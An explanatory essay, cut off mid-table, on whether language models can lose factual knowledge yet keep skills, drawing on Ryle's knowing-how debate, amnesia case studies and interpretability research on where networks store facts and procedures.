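# Can neural networks lose factual knowledge and keep their skills?

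## What are knowing-that and knowing-how, and how are they tested in a network?

Philosophers distinguish knowing-that from knowing-how. Knowing-that, or factual knowledge, is knowledge of facts that a sentence can state, such as "Paris is the capital of France." Knowing-how, or skill, is the ability to carry out a procedure, such as swimming or long division, including in new cases. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appear to have some of each. A model can name the capital of France, and it can also put a list of invented names in alphabetical order.

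A model learns facts and skills from the same text in the same training, so it isn't obvious that one can be removed without the other. AI developers have a practical reason to try, because a model that lacked the facts a person needs to make a dangerous pathogen, but could still reason about biology in general, would be safer to release and nearly as useful. Whether such a model is possible depends partly on how networks work and partly on what the two kinds of knowledge are. Philosophers have debated the second question since the 1940s.

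### Ryle and the stupid chess player

The modern distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that to do something intelligently is first to consider some true propositions about how to do it and then to act on them.

Ryle asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid one doesn't. The clever player could teach the stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of, and the stupid one could memorise them all and recite them on demand, yet still play badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concluded that no list of truths would have made him a clever player just by being told to him. One could object that he learned the maxims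 only by rote and never really knew them, but a further maxim about how to use them would not help, because he would have to apply that one too.

The general argument behind the example is a regress. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition. Considering propositions is also something that people do well or badly. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a hero about to swim out to a drowning man. Of the thousands of maxims he knows, the hero has to think of a relevant one and not a cooking recipe. If picking the maxim is also an intelligent act, then by the same rule he must first consider a proposition about how to pick maxims, and before that another, without end, so he could never start swimming.

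A second version, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, concerns reasoning. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher offers an extra premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. No number of extra premises will help, because he knows every truth he needs but lacks the ability to draw the conclusion from them. This version bears most directly on language models, since reasoning is the skill that developers would most like to keep.

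The chess player has the facts without the skill, and *The Concept of Mind* also describes the reverse case. A boy learns the rules of chess by heart, then learns to play without thinking of them, and eventually can no longer state them. He can teach a beginner only by making correct moves and undoing the beginner's wrong ones. Ryle accepted that this boy knows how to play.

Ryle also held that knowing-that depends on knowing-how. Someone might recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list, but be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way, or to correct another person's bad estimate. Most people would say that he no longer knows the distance, or that he has stored it where he can't reach it. Ryle called this museum-possession of a fact, as opposed to workshop-possession. It follows that a person could lose any particular fact and keep his skills,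 but if he lost every skill of using facts, he could at most recite them.

### The intellectualist reply and the opposite reduction

Ryle's regress argument assumes that people must contemplate a piece of knowledge before they can use it. Carl Ginet replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, that they plainly don't. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because he knows that this opens the door, without first thinking about that fact. If knowledge of facts can guide action directly, the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders have built later versions of the argument without this assumption, but intellectualists answer that these threaten Ryle's own position just as much.

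In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a new form of intellectualism, the view that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. Part of their case is grammatical. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so they argue that it should be analyzed in the same way. On their account, Mary knows how to swim if and only if, for some way *w* of swimming, she knows that *w* is a way in which she herself could swim. Knowing one way is enough, just as a person who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

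As it stands, this account credits people with know-how they lack. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that she could swim in that way too. The learner now knows the proposition but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore require that a person know it under a practical mode of presentation, which roughly means thinking of the way of swimming as someone who can do it would, rather than as a spectator would. Critics have complained that this requirement is just know-how under another name, and *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argues that it cannot solve the problem of the learner. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to computer programs. On her account, to represent a task practically is to break it down into the smallest operations that the system can already perform. Practical knowledge then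 guarantees ability, which solves the problem of the learner but may leave little difference between her view and Ryle's. The dispute continues, and *Dumb like a fox?* (Robertson and Springle, 2026) argues that Ryle's side gives the better account of the skilled behaviour of animals.

Other philosophers reduce knowing-that to knowing-how. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington argue that to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground that representation in the fact, use the representation to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. They call this view practicalism and support it with evidence from neuroscience that brains build internal models of the world to guide behaviour.

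The three positions disagree less than one might expect about whether a person can lose one kind of knowledge without the other. If Ryle is right, facts and skills are different things, and a person can lose the facts first. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a person can forget the names of Europe's rivers and still be able to add, because the two involve different propositions. Their view does rule out a skill that survives the loss of every proposition about how to exercise it, and philosophers have argued over whether amnesic patients who acquire new motor skills are such a case. Someone who can no longer put a skill into words is not a counterexample, since knowledge in the practical mode may never have been in words. For a practicalist, knowing a fact is itself a bundle of abilities, so a person could lose part of that knowledge and, for example, still recognise the right answer while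 being unable to produce it. A wide enough loss of skill would then mean losing the facts too.

On all three views, a model could lose its knowledge of geography and still be able to add. It is less clear which facts it could lose without losing the skill. Adding long numbers requires the sums of single digits, and none of these views gives a clear answer on whether "seven and five make twelve" is a fact or part of the skill.

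### What a language model consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a typical language model, that determine which output it computes from a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter training on chosen material, for instance to make the model answer questions helpfully or refuse certain requests. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The weights don't contain a list of facts from which an engineer could delete an entry.

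Most language models are transformers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the design with the input "The Eiffel Tower is in". An embedding layer first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at "in" can take up information from "Eiffel" and "Tower". The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, an output layer converts the final vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest. Researchers have run experiments to test the guess that MLP layers hold the facts and attention layers carry out the procedures.

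Budding argues that a set of weights can know things in a limited sense, which the philosopher Martin Davies worked out in 1990 and called tacit knowledge. It lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Explicit knowledge can be read off the system, as a programmer reads a database entry. In mere conformity, a system's behaviour happens to fit a rule, whatever goes on inside. With tacit knowledge, nobody can read the rule off the system, but some internal structure that corresponds to the rule causes the behaviour.

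A network that completes twelve differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" might have memorised twelve separate pairs of prompt and answer, or it might produce all twelve answers through one shared internal cause. The answers are the same either way, but researchers can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the network. Altering a shared cause changes all twelve answers, while altering one memorised pair changes only one. Only the network with the shared cause has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Budding finds preliminary evidence for such shared causes in experiments where researchers changed a fact inside the language model GPT-J and answers to reworded questions mostly changed with it.

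The tacit knowledge Budding describes is still knowledge of facts, held in a form that nobody can read directly, rather than practical knowledge. Budding also cautions that the edits sometimes failed to carry over to a rewording and sometimes disturbed unrelated answers. One possible reason is that the same units take part in many predictions, in which case removing one piece of knowledge could damage others.

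### Testing for facts and for skills

A model's factual knowledge can be defined, without settling whether the model believes anything, as the answers it can give from its weights alone. In a closed-book test, which measures this knowledge, the experimenter asks a question and supplies nothing else. In an open-book test, the experimenter asks the same question but also supplies a text that contains the answer. A model that fails the closed-book test and passes the open-book one can evidently understand the question, find the relevant sentence and phrase a reply, so it failed the first test because it lacked the fact. It helps if some of the texts describe invented things, such as a fictional river, because then a correct answer can only have come from the text.

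Ryle's example of the man who can recite road distances suggests a way to improve the closed-book test. Reciting a fact is weak evidence of knowing it, so better questions require the model to use the fact. For example, a question could ask which of two rivers is longer instead of how long one of them is.

The main danger in testing a skill is mistaking memory for ability. Ryle observed that a boy who gives the answer to a multiplication by rote may say the same number as one who works it out. Similarly, he argued that whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or marksmanship shows in his other shots, as the wind, the range and the target's position change. A common sum or textbook puzzle may appear thousands of times in a language model's training text, so a test of procedure has to use inputs that don't appear there, and enough varied ones that luck can't account for the score. Adding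 pairs of random twelve-digit numbers is a suitable test, because no text could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

If an experimenter alters some weights and the closed-book score collapses while the addition score holds, that is only weak evidence that facts and skills are separate in the network. Recall may simply have been the harder task, and so the more easily disrupted. Similarly, a person who has slept badly may fail at a crossword and still tie his shoes, but this doesn't show that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain.

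A network can lose factual recall and keep a skill even if no part of it is used only for facts. Suppose that closed-book recall and addition draw on one shared resource, and that having more of it never lowers the score on either task. If recall needs 90 per cent of the original resource and addition needs only 50 per cent, an intervention that leaves 70 per cent will ruin recall and spare addition.

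A double dissociation is a pair of findings in which one change harms ability A but not B, and another harms B but not A. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect mental abilities, rely on such pairs. A single resource cannot produce one. Suppose the first intervention leaves an amount *r*₁ of the resource and the second leaves *r*₂. If recall is worse after the first, so that *c*(*r*₁) < *c*(*r*₂), then *r*₁ must be smaller than *r*₂. If addition is better after the first, so that *p*(*r*₁) > *p*(*r*₂), then *r*₁ must be larger than *r*₂. Both cannot be true, so the two tasks must depend on at least two things that can vary separately. These things need not be in different layers, and they may share most of their weights.

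### Three senses of "lost"

When a model stops giving an answer, the fact may be lost in any of three senses.

A model that seems to have lost a fact may still have it but not state it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions on a subject, or to answer them vaguely, while the answer remains easy to get. Rewording the question, putting it in a story, or asking it in another language is often enough.

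The fact may be *not accessible*, meaning that the weights still store it but no ordinary prompt brings it out. People experience this when they can't recall a name but remember it an hour later.

Or it may be *not stored*, meaning the weights no longer contain it and the model would have to relearn it.

The distinction between storage and access matters most when someone wants to recover the fact. The first sense might be enough for a chatbot that shouldn't bring up a private person's address in conversation, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Unfortunately, the third sense is also the hardest to establish, because an experimenter can't look up a fact in the weights and can only report that every attempt to recover it has failed so far.

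### A worked example

The table below shows invented scores for an imaginary model on three tests: 500 closed-book questions about European rivers, the same 500 questions with a passage that contains the answer, and 500 additions of random twelve-digit numbers. The first row shows the original model's scores, and each of the other rows shows a possible result of altering its weights.

| Per cent correct (invented) | Closed-book | Open-book | Addition on new inputs |
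|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| Result A | 10 | 94 | 89 |
| Result B | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Result C | 78 | 60 | 30 |
| Result D | 10 | 15 | 89 |

Someone trying to remove facts and keep skills would want result A, in which the model can't answer from its weights but reads a passage and adds numbers as well as before. In result B, the closed-book score is the same, but all the other scores have fallen too, which suggests general damage. An experimenter who ran only the closed-book test could not tell the two results apart.

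Result C is the reverse of A: the facts are nearly intact and the skill is badly damaged. The open-book score also drops, as expected, because finding an answer in a passage is partly a procedure. If one intervention on the model produced A and a different one produced C, the two results would form a double dissociation, because recall is lower in A than in C (10 against 78) and addition is lower in C than in A (30 against 89). Unlike A alone, the pair would rule out the explanation that recall and addition depend on a single shared resource.

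In result D, the model fails to give an answer that is in the passage provided, although its arithmetic is fine. Loss of the facts can't explain that. The most likely cause is that the intervention trained the model to avoid the whole subject of rivers, so it still has the facts but doesn't state them. An open-book test about mountains would check this, because a model that had lost the ability to read a passage would fail that test too.

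A relearning test can help determine which sense of "lost" applies to A. The experimenter briefly fine-tunes the model from that result on 20 of the river questions with their answers, then asks the other 480 again. If the score on those jumps from 10 to 70, and the 20 give no clue to the rest, the model can't have learned the other answers from the fine-tuning. The weights still held them, and the intervention had only destroyed access to them. If the score stays near 10, the case for real erasure is stronger, though longer or cleverer training might still recover the answers.

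## Can people lose facts and keep skills?

Some brain injuries damage a person's memory for facts far more than their skills. Most of the evidence comes from people with amnesia. In anterograde amnesia, a person can't form lasting new memories after the injury. In retrograde amnesia, they lose memories from before it. Removing facts from a trained model resembles retrograde amnesia, because the model has already learned them. However, the most famous experiments on amnesia concern the anterograde form.

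### H.M. and the mirror

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old American, known as H.M., to control his epilepsy. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, the operation destroyed nearly all of the amygdala and roughly the front half of the hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe. Afterwards H.M. forgot new facts and events within minutes, but his intelligence was unharmed, and at 44 he had an IQ of 116.

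The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace a five-pointed star, staying between its double lines, while he could see his hand only in a mirror. The reversal makes most people move the wrong way at the corners. H.M. made 30 attempts over three days. Psychology Wizard's *Scoville & Milner (1957)*, a summary for students, reports that he made 30 errors on the first attempt and 10 by the seventh. He began the second day with 25 errors but soon made fewer than 10, and on the third day he made fewer than 5 on each attempt. Yet each day he had no memory of the task, and it didn't feel familiar to him.

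He did much worse on a maze, making no progress in 252 attempts. Learning a maze means remembering the correct turns, which is closer to knowing facts than to having a skill. Even so, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* that he could retain a little of very simple mazes.

Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, found that H.M. kept his mirror-tracing skill for a year. Their patients, some with amnesia and some with Alzheimer's disease, also transferred the skill normally to a different pattern, which they could not have done if they had only memorised a series of hand movements.

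In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the result to a skill that involves little movement. Their amnesic patients practised reading sets of three words in mirror writing. Over three daily sessions the patients got faster at the same rate as healthy people, and they still had the skill three months later. Healthy people read repeated sets especially fast because they remembered the words, but the patients gained much less from the repetition. They had learned to read mirror writing without learning which words they had read. Cohen and Squire described this as a split between knowing how and knowing that, which neuroscientists now usually call procedural and declarative memory.

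The pattern extends beyond a few patients. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, in which the player tries to keep a stylus on a moving target, and all 28 learned it normally. They also studied a patient called Boswell, who had one of the worst impairments on record in learning facts of every kind but acquired and retained motor skills as well as healthy people did.

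### Patients with the opposite pattern

Amnesia provides only half of a double dissociation, so researchers looked for people with the opposite problem. They found some among patients with Parkinson's disease, which kills the cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire had amnesic patients and Parkinson's patients play a weather-forecasting game. On each trial the player saw one or more of four cards, guessed rain or sunshine, and then learned whether the guess was right. Each card predicted the weather only some of the time, so remembering a single trial helped little, and players improved by gradually learning the odds. Over the first 50 trials the amnesic patients improved as much as healthy people, but they did badly on multiple-choice questions about the session. The Parkinson's patients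 remembered the session normally but failed to learn the game, which completes the double dissociation.

Parkinson's disease can also impair motor learning. In *Gestures make memories, but what kind?*, Klooster, Cook and colleagues (2015) tested nine patients on rotor pursuit. Between two blocks of practice, the patients' time on target rose by 13 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in healthy people, although the two groups recalled word lists about equally well. The researchers had picked only patients who improved by less than 30 per cent, so the study shows that poor motor learning can occur with normal recall, but not how common this is.

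The weather game is a less pure test of skill than it seemed. Amnesic patients keep up with healthy people early on but fall behind later (Shohamy, 2009), so memory for facts probably helps in the later stages. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price found that healthy older people did badly at it too, and concluded that players rely on conscious reasoning. Shohamy (2004) linked the Parkinson's patients' difficulty to feedback. They had trouble learning from being told whether a guess was right, but could learn by watching cards and weather appear together.

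Skill learning also includes more than one ability. Huntington's disease, too, damages the basal ganglia. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996) tested patients on two tasks that people with amnesia perform normally. The patients failed to learn a classification task like the weather game, but learned to recognise strings of letters that followed hidden rules.

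### People who lost what they already knew

LSJ is a closer match to a model with facts removed. She was a professional illustrator who had drawn covers for the *New Yorker*, and she also played the viola, flew her own planes and was a keen student of American history. In 2007, when she was 57, a viral brain infection destroyed almost her entire hippocampus on both sides and much of the front of her left temporal lobe. Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, tested her on three everyday subjects and three in which she had been an expert. For each subject, she took a recall test and then a recognition test. These are her scores from the first of two rounds, with the average for healthy people of similar age and education. For paintings and classical music, the healthy people also had a similar background in the subject.

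| Per cent correct | LSJ, recall | Healthy people, recall | LSJ, recognition | Healthy people, recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logos | 10 | 74 | 59 | 93 |
| Songs for occasions | 20 | 90 | 60 | over 99 |
| Sports | 29 | 91 | 56 | 98 |
| Painters of famous works | 2 | 71 | 49 | 92 |
| Composers of famous works | 0 | 43 | 33 | 74 |
| US history | 40 | 91 | 69 | 97 |

The only painter she named in either round was Leonardo da Vinci. She was also unsure whether she had ever been married, although she had been married for about ten years.

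The recognition scores help show whether she had lost the facts or just couldn't recall them. Guessing would score 33 per cent in the first five subjects, where she chose among three answers, and 50 per cent in US history, where she said whether a named man had been president. She did no better than chance on composers. She scored 59 per cent on logos, so she must have kept some knowledge that she couldn't recall unaided.

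LSJ's vocabulary and general intelligence stayed in the normal range. She copied a complicated figure almost perfectly, scoring 34 out of 36, but scored zero when she tried to draw it from memory ten minutes later. She still draws in a style that is recognisably hers. She can sight-read viola music, which is a good test of skill because the music is new to her, and she improvises in keeping with the piece. But the evidence for her skills is less exact than the evidence for her losses. Gregory and colleagues compared her with healthy people on about 300 factual questions, but only described her drawing and playing, so they could have missed a partial decline in either.

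Later tests showed that she had also kept factual knowledge used in her skills, which were art, music, flying and driving. For example, she still knew things a person needs to know to make a picture, though she couldn't say who had painted a famous one.

*Amnesia in an actor*, by Kopelman and Morton, describes AB, an amnesic actor who didn't recognise passages from plays he had once performed at all. Yet he relearned them faster than he learned passages from plays that were new to him, which suggests that his brain still stored something of the old plays. This is the human counterpart of a relearning test on a neural network.

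Semantic dementia is a disease in which the front of the temporal lobes wastes away. Patients gradually lose the meanings of words and their knowledge of what objects are, both of which LSJ kept. Some skills can survive the disease. In 2001 Marinella Cappelletti, Brian Butterworth and Michael Kopelman described IH, a patient who had lost most of his knowledge of words and objects but could still calculate with numbers of several digits. Other researchers have since found patients whose arithmetic did decline.

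*Tool use disorders after left brain damage* reviews studies in which people with semantic dementia used everyday tools badly but could still solve mechanical problems, such as working out which of several unfamiliar tools would lift an object. A person can solve such a problem by looking at the shapes of the parts, but has to know what a corkscrew is for in order to use it. People with damage to the left side of the brain often have difficulty with both tasks, but manage familiar tools better than mechanical problems.

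People who lose a skill can also lose some facts. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes AA, a man who could no longer properly perform the actions for using tools. He scored 87 per cent at matching tools that serve the same function, close to the 89 per cent scored by healthy people. On questions about exactly how to use a tool, he scored 47 per cent and healthy people scored 93 per cent.

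### What H.M. had to be told each day

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley, who defended intellectualism with Williamson, and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argue that H.M. never acquired a skill. They start from the observation that people control their skills. A skilled person can decide when to use a skill, and can even make mistakes on purpose, as a clown does when he trips. To have this control, she must know what she could do to begin. An archer, for example, knows that she could start by fitting an arrow to the bow.

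On their view, this is knowledge of a fact, and a complex skill requires a lot of it because the right way to begin depends on the situation. A sailor, for example, has to do different things in a storm and in calm weather. As in Stanley's account with Williamson, a person can have this knowledge without being able to describe it in words. A punch-drunk boxer can still swing his fists and say that this is how he fights a left-hander.

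H.M. lacked such knowledge at the start of every session, so the experimenter gave him the instructions each day, and he used them before he forgot them. Stanley and Krakauer also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose wasn't clear from their appearance. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because the experimenters explained the tools again each day. A tennis player who had to be told what a racket is before every match would not count as skilled.

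According to Stanley and Krakauer, these patients improved only in motor acuity, meaning that their movements became smoother and less variable. They compare this to getting better at judging the angle of a line, which takes practice but isn't knowledge. A skill such as tennis combines acuity with knowledge of which action to choose, and the player keeps improving both. They conclude that neuroscience doesn't support a division between practical and theoretical activities. Mathematicians, too, depend on a great deal of unconscious mental processing.

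The two sides disagree partly about what "skill" means. Both agree that H.M. needed the instructions while he worked, and that something in him improved even though he forgot them. In the terms used for testing models, he failed the closed-book test and passed the open-book one. That could be acceptable to someone who wants a model to lose facts and keep skills, since a user can put the instructions in the prompt.

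Some evidence suggests that amnesia can also spare more than acuity. Shadmehr and Krakauer (2007) describe a two-day experiment in which H.M. used the handle of a robotic arm to steer a cursor towards targets on a screen. On the first day he sat and waited for instructions, as every newcomer did. On the second day he didn't remember the machine, but he took hold of the handle unprompted and looked at the screen for a target. He seemed to know what to do to begin, which Stanley and Krakauer think he didn't know. They could reply that he knew a fact he couldn't state, but that would mean at least one fact about the task had survived his amnesia and he didn't depend entirely on each day's instructions.

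With enough training, some patients can also retain the instructions themselves. Glisky and Schacter taught amnesic patients to operate a computer, which requires knowledge as well as practice, and the patients remembered how to do it long afterwards (*Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders*, 1988).

Acuity may not even explain the mirror drawing. People adjust unconsciously when something distorts their view of their hand, but *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) points out that in a mirror this adjustment makes performance worse, even after a few days of practice. H.M. presumably couldn't rely on a remembered strategy either, so it is unclear how he learned the task.

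In *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures is not Dependent on Maintenance of Declarative* (Baranski, Byrnes and colleagues, 2026), 136 healthy students sorted words into categories such as relatives, then were distracted and asked to name the categories. They then judged new pairs of words faster and more accurately when the pairs came from the practised categories, even where they had forgotten the category's name. The effect was small, with 90 per cent correct against 87. The students had also forgotten only what was in the session, and still knew the facts the task required, such as that an uncle is a relative.

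LSJ's case fits Stanley and Krakauer's account better than H.M.'s does. She kept her skills and remembered facts about how to use them, as one would expect if the skills depended on those facts.

### One memory system or two?

Other critics accept the test results but deny that they reveal two kinds of memory. In 1998 Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki reanalysed experiments in which people studied patterns of dots. Amnesic patients were almost as good as healthy people at telling whether a new pattern belonged to the same family as the ones they had studied, but much worse at recognising particular patterns they had seen. Nosofsky and Zaki reproduced both results with a model with only one store of memories.

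In this model, a test pattern activates each stored pattern with strength *e*^(−*cd*), where *d* is how different the two patterns are and *c* is how finely the person's memory distinguishes patterns. Amnesia lowers *c*. As an invented example, suppose a studied pattern is at distance 0 from its stored copy, a new pattern from the same family is at distance 1, and an unrelated pattern is at distance 4. If *c* is 2, the three strengths are 1, 0.14 and 0.0003. If *c* falls to 0.5, they become 1, 0.61 and 0.14. The gap between the studied pattern and the new family member shrinks from 0.86 to 0.39, which makes recognition harder. The gap between the new family member and the unrelated pattern grows from 0.14 to 0.47, so the person can still sort patterns into families.

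Squire and Knowlton's patient E.P. was a strong counterexample to the idea that people have a single memory store. He recognised studied patterns no better than chance, but was normal at sorting new ones by whether they belonged to the same family. If his only store was empty, it couldn't have helped him sort. In 1999 Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery told students that patterns had flashed on a screen too briefly to be seen, though none had been shown. The students still sorted the test patterns well above chance, because they could notice during the test that members of the family resembled one another. E.P. could have sorted the patterns in the same way, without remembering any he had studied.

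These arguments weaken the evidence from classification more than the evidence from movement. H.M. made far fewer errors at the start of his third day of mirror drawing than at the start of his first, and he can't have learned that during the third day's test. A single-system theory also has to explain why Parkinson's patients who remember a session well fail to learn the task. Its supporters can point to other causes, such as difficulty with feedback or conscious reasoning. This is plausible for the weather game but less convincing for rotor pursuit, where the patients began at speeds adjusted to their own ability and still improved less.

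### Separate structures in the brain

If the hippocampus and the basal ganglia support different kinds of learning, damage to both regions should impair both kinds. *Amnesia Associated with Bilateral Hippocampal and Bilateral Basal Ganglia Lesions in Anoxia* (Haut, Hogg and colleagues, 2017) describes a 55-year-old man with this damage, caused by a lack of oxygen after a heart attack. He couldn't retain a list of words. When he repeatedly joined scattered numbers in order, his time fell from 30 seconds to 15, but half an hour later it had risen to 24. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease, who had damage to the hippocampus but none reported to the basal ganglia, went from 37 seconds to 20 and needed only 23 after the same delay. Haut and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. The test is also an imperfect measure of skill, because remembering where the numbers are is partly factual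 knowledge.

The patients provide good evidence that facts and skills can be partly separated. A person can forget who composed a piece and still play it from the page, or forget what most objects are and still do arithmetic. Facts about how to carry out an action are harder to separate from the skill. LSJ kept many of them along with her skills, and AA lost many of them along with his. In the brain, the separation has a physical basis. Disease or surgery can damage the hippocampus and leave the basal ganglia alone because they are different structures in different places. A language model's transformer blocks all start out alike, so any division between its facts and its skills would have to develop during training.

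## Are facts and skills learned and stored separately in a network?

A language model learns facts and skills from the same training text, but it could learn them from different documents within that text, or store them in different weights. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 math problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to each answer.

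The direct way to measure a document's contribution would be to retrain the model without it and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. The calculation starts from two gradients. A gradient is a list of small changes, one for each weight, that would make a given text more probable. If the changes that favour a document also favour the answer, training on that document probably helped the model to produce the answer. In symbols,

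influence = *g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_d,

where *g*ₐ is the gradient for the answer and *g*_d the gradient for the document. The matrix *H*⁻¹ allows for the rest of the training data, which holds some combinations of weights firmly in place and leaves others free to move.

Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the other slope questions. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, so each fact seemed to depend on its own documents. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either.

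The most influential documents for factual and mathematical questions also differed in content. For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, which got more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the training data with the answer to a step of the calculation, but these ranked outside the top 500. The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. The larger model's top 100 included a formula or code for calculating slopes for all 20 slope questions.

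These results suggest that a model learns a procedure from many examples of it and a fact from texts that state the fact. However, the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the rest may have included documents that mattered more. The calculation also counted only the MLP weights and treated the attention weights as fixed, so it could have missed much of what the models learned about procedures. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), which has the same limitation, traced reasoning to fine-tuning examples and found that hard mathematics problems also improved coding, and easy coding problems also improved mathematics.

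A later study suggests that models learn facts from less specific sources than it seemed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, then retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they removed every mention. The first model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and the retrained model still got roughly 400 of these right in a multiple-choice test. For the facts it lost, the researchers checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. At most 26 per cent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and with one version of the method, 66 per cent mentioned only one. A model may therefore learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland partly from sentences that are just about Warsaw. Such sentences are still specific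 to the subject, unlike a formula that works for every slope, but they would be much harder to find and remove.

### Memories in the MLP layers

The guess that MLP layers hold the facts has a basis in how they work. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that an MLP layer, which it calls a feed-forward layer, has almost the same form as a lookup table. The layer compares its input vector **x** with a set of stored vectors called keys, *K*, which gives a list of match strengths:

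**m** = *f*(**x** · *K*ᵀ).

The function *f* sets negative matches to zero. The layer then adds up a second set of stored vectors, called values, each multiplied by the strength of its match. On this view, a key might respond to text about the Eiffel Tower, and its value would then make "Paris" more likely to be the next word.

An attention layer also has weights called keys and values, but they do a different job. The query and key weights determine which earlier positions each position takes information from, and the value and output weights determine what information it takes and in what form. Following a procedure often means finding the right item in the input and moving it to where the next step needs it, so attention seems suited to procedures. Neither description shows what a trained model actually uses each part for.

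### A model with a measured amount of memory

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, tested this in a small transformer with 25 million weights, which they trained from scratch so they could control exactly what it saw. In place of facts, they used 196,000 random sequences of 64 tokens. The model couldn't work out one sequence from another, so it had to memorise each of them.

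They measured this memory in bits. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so guessing it blindly costs 11 bits. The first token of a sequence doesn't count, which leaves 63 tokens and a maximum of 693 bits. For each sequence, the amount memorised is

max{0, 693 + Σ log₂ *p*ₜ},

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position *t* after seeing the tokens before it. A model that is certain of every token scores 693, and one that guesses blindly scores 0. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, it scores 630.

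The skill was searching a graph, a network of 32 points joined by lines. Given a description of the graph, a start and a target, the model had to list, in order, the lines that a search would follow. Breadth-first search reaches every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as possible before backing up. Peng and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 graphs that it had not seen in training and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

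They first trained the whole model on the random sequences and breadth-first search together. It solved 93 per cent of the new graphs and memorised about 3.6 bits per weight, close to the most that a model of this kind can hold. They then trained copies of this model further, either on depth-first search or on new random sequences, letting only one group of weights change in each copy. The MLP layers have almost four times as many weights as either attention group, so the researchers also ran a version in which only part of the MLP could change.

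| Weights allowed to change | New skill: depth-first search, % correct | Old sequences kept after learning it, % | New sequences memorised, bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 91.2 | 54 | 1.54 |
| Value and output | 91.2 | 19 | 2.30 |
| MLP, all | 90.5 | 28 | 2.80 |
| MLP, same number of weights as query and key | about 86 | 39 | 2.70 |

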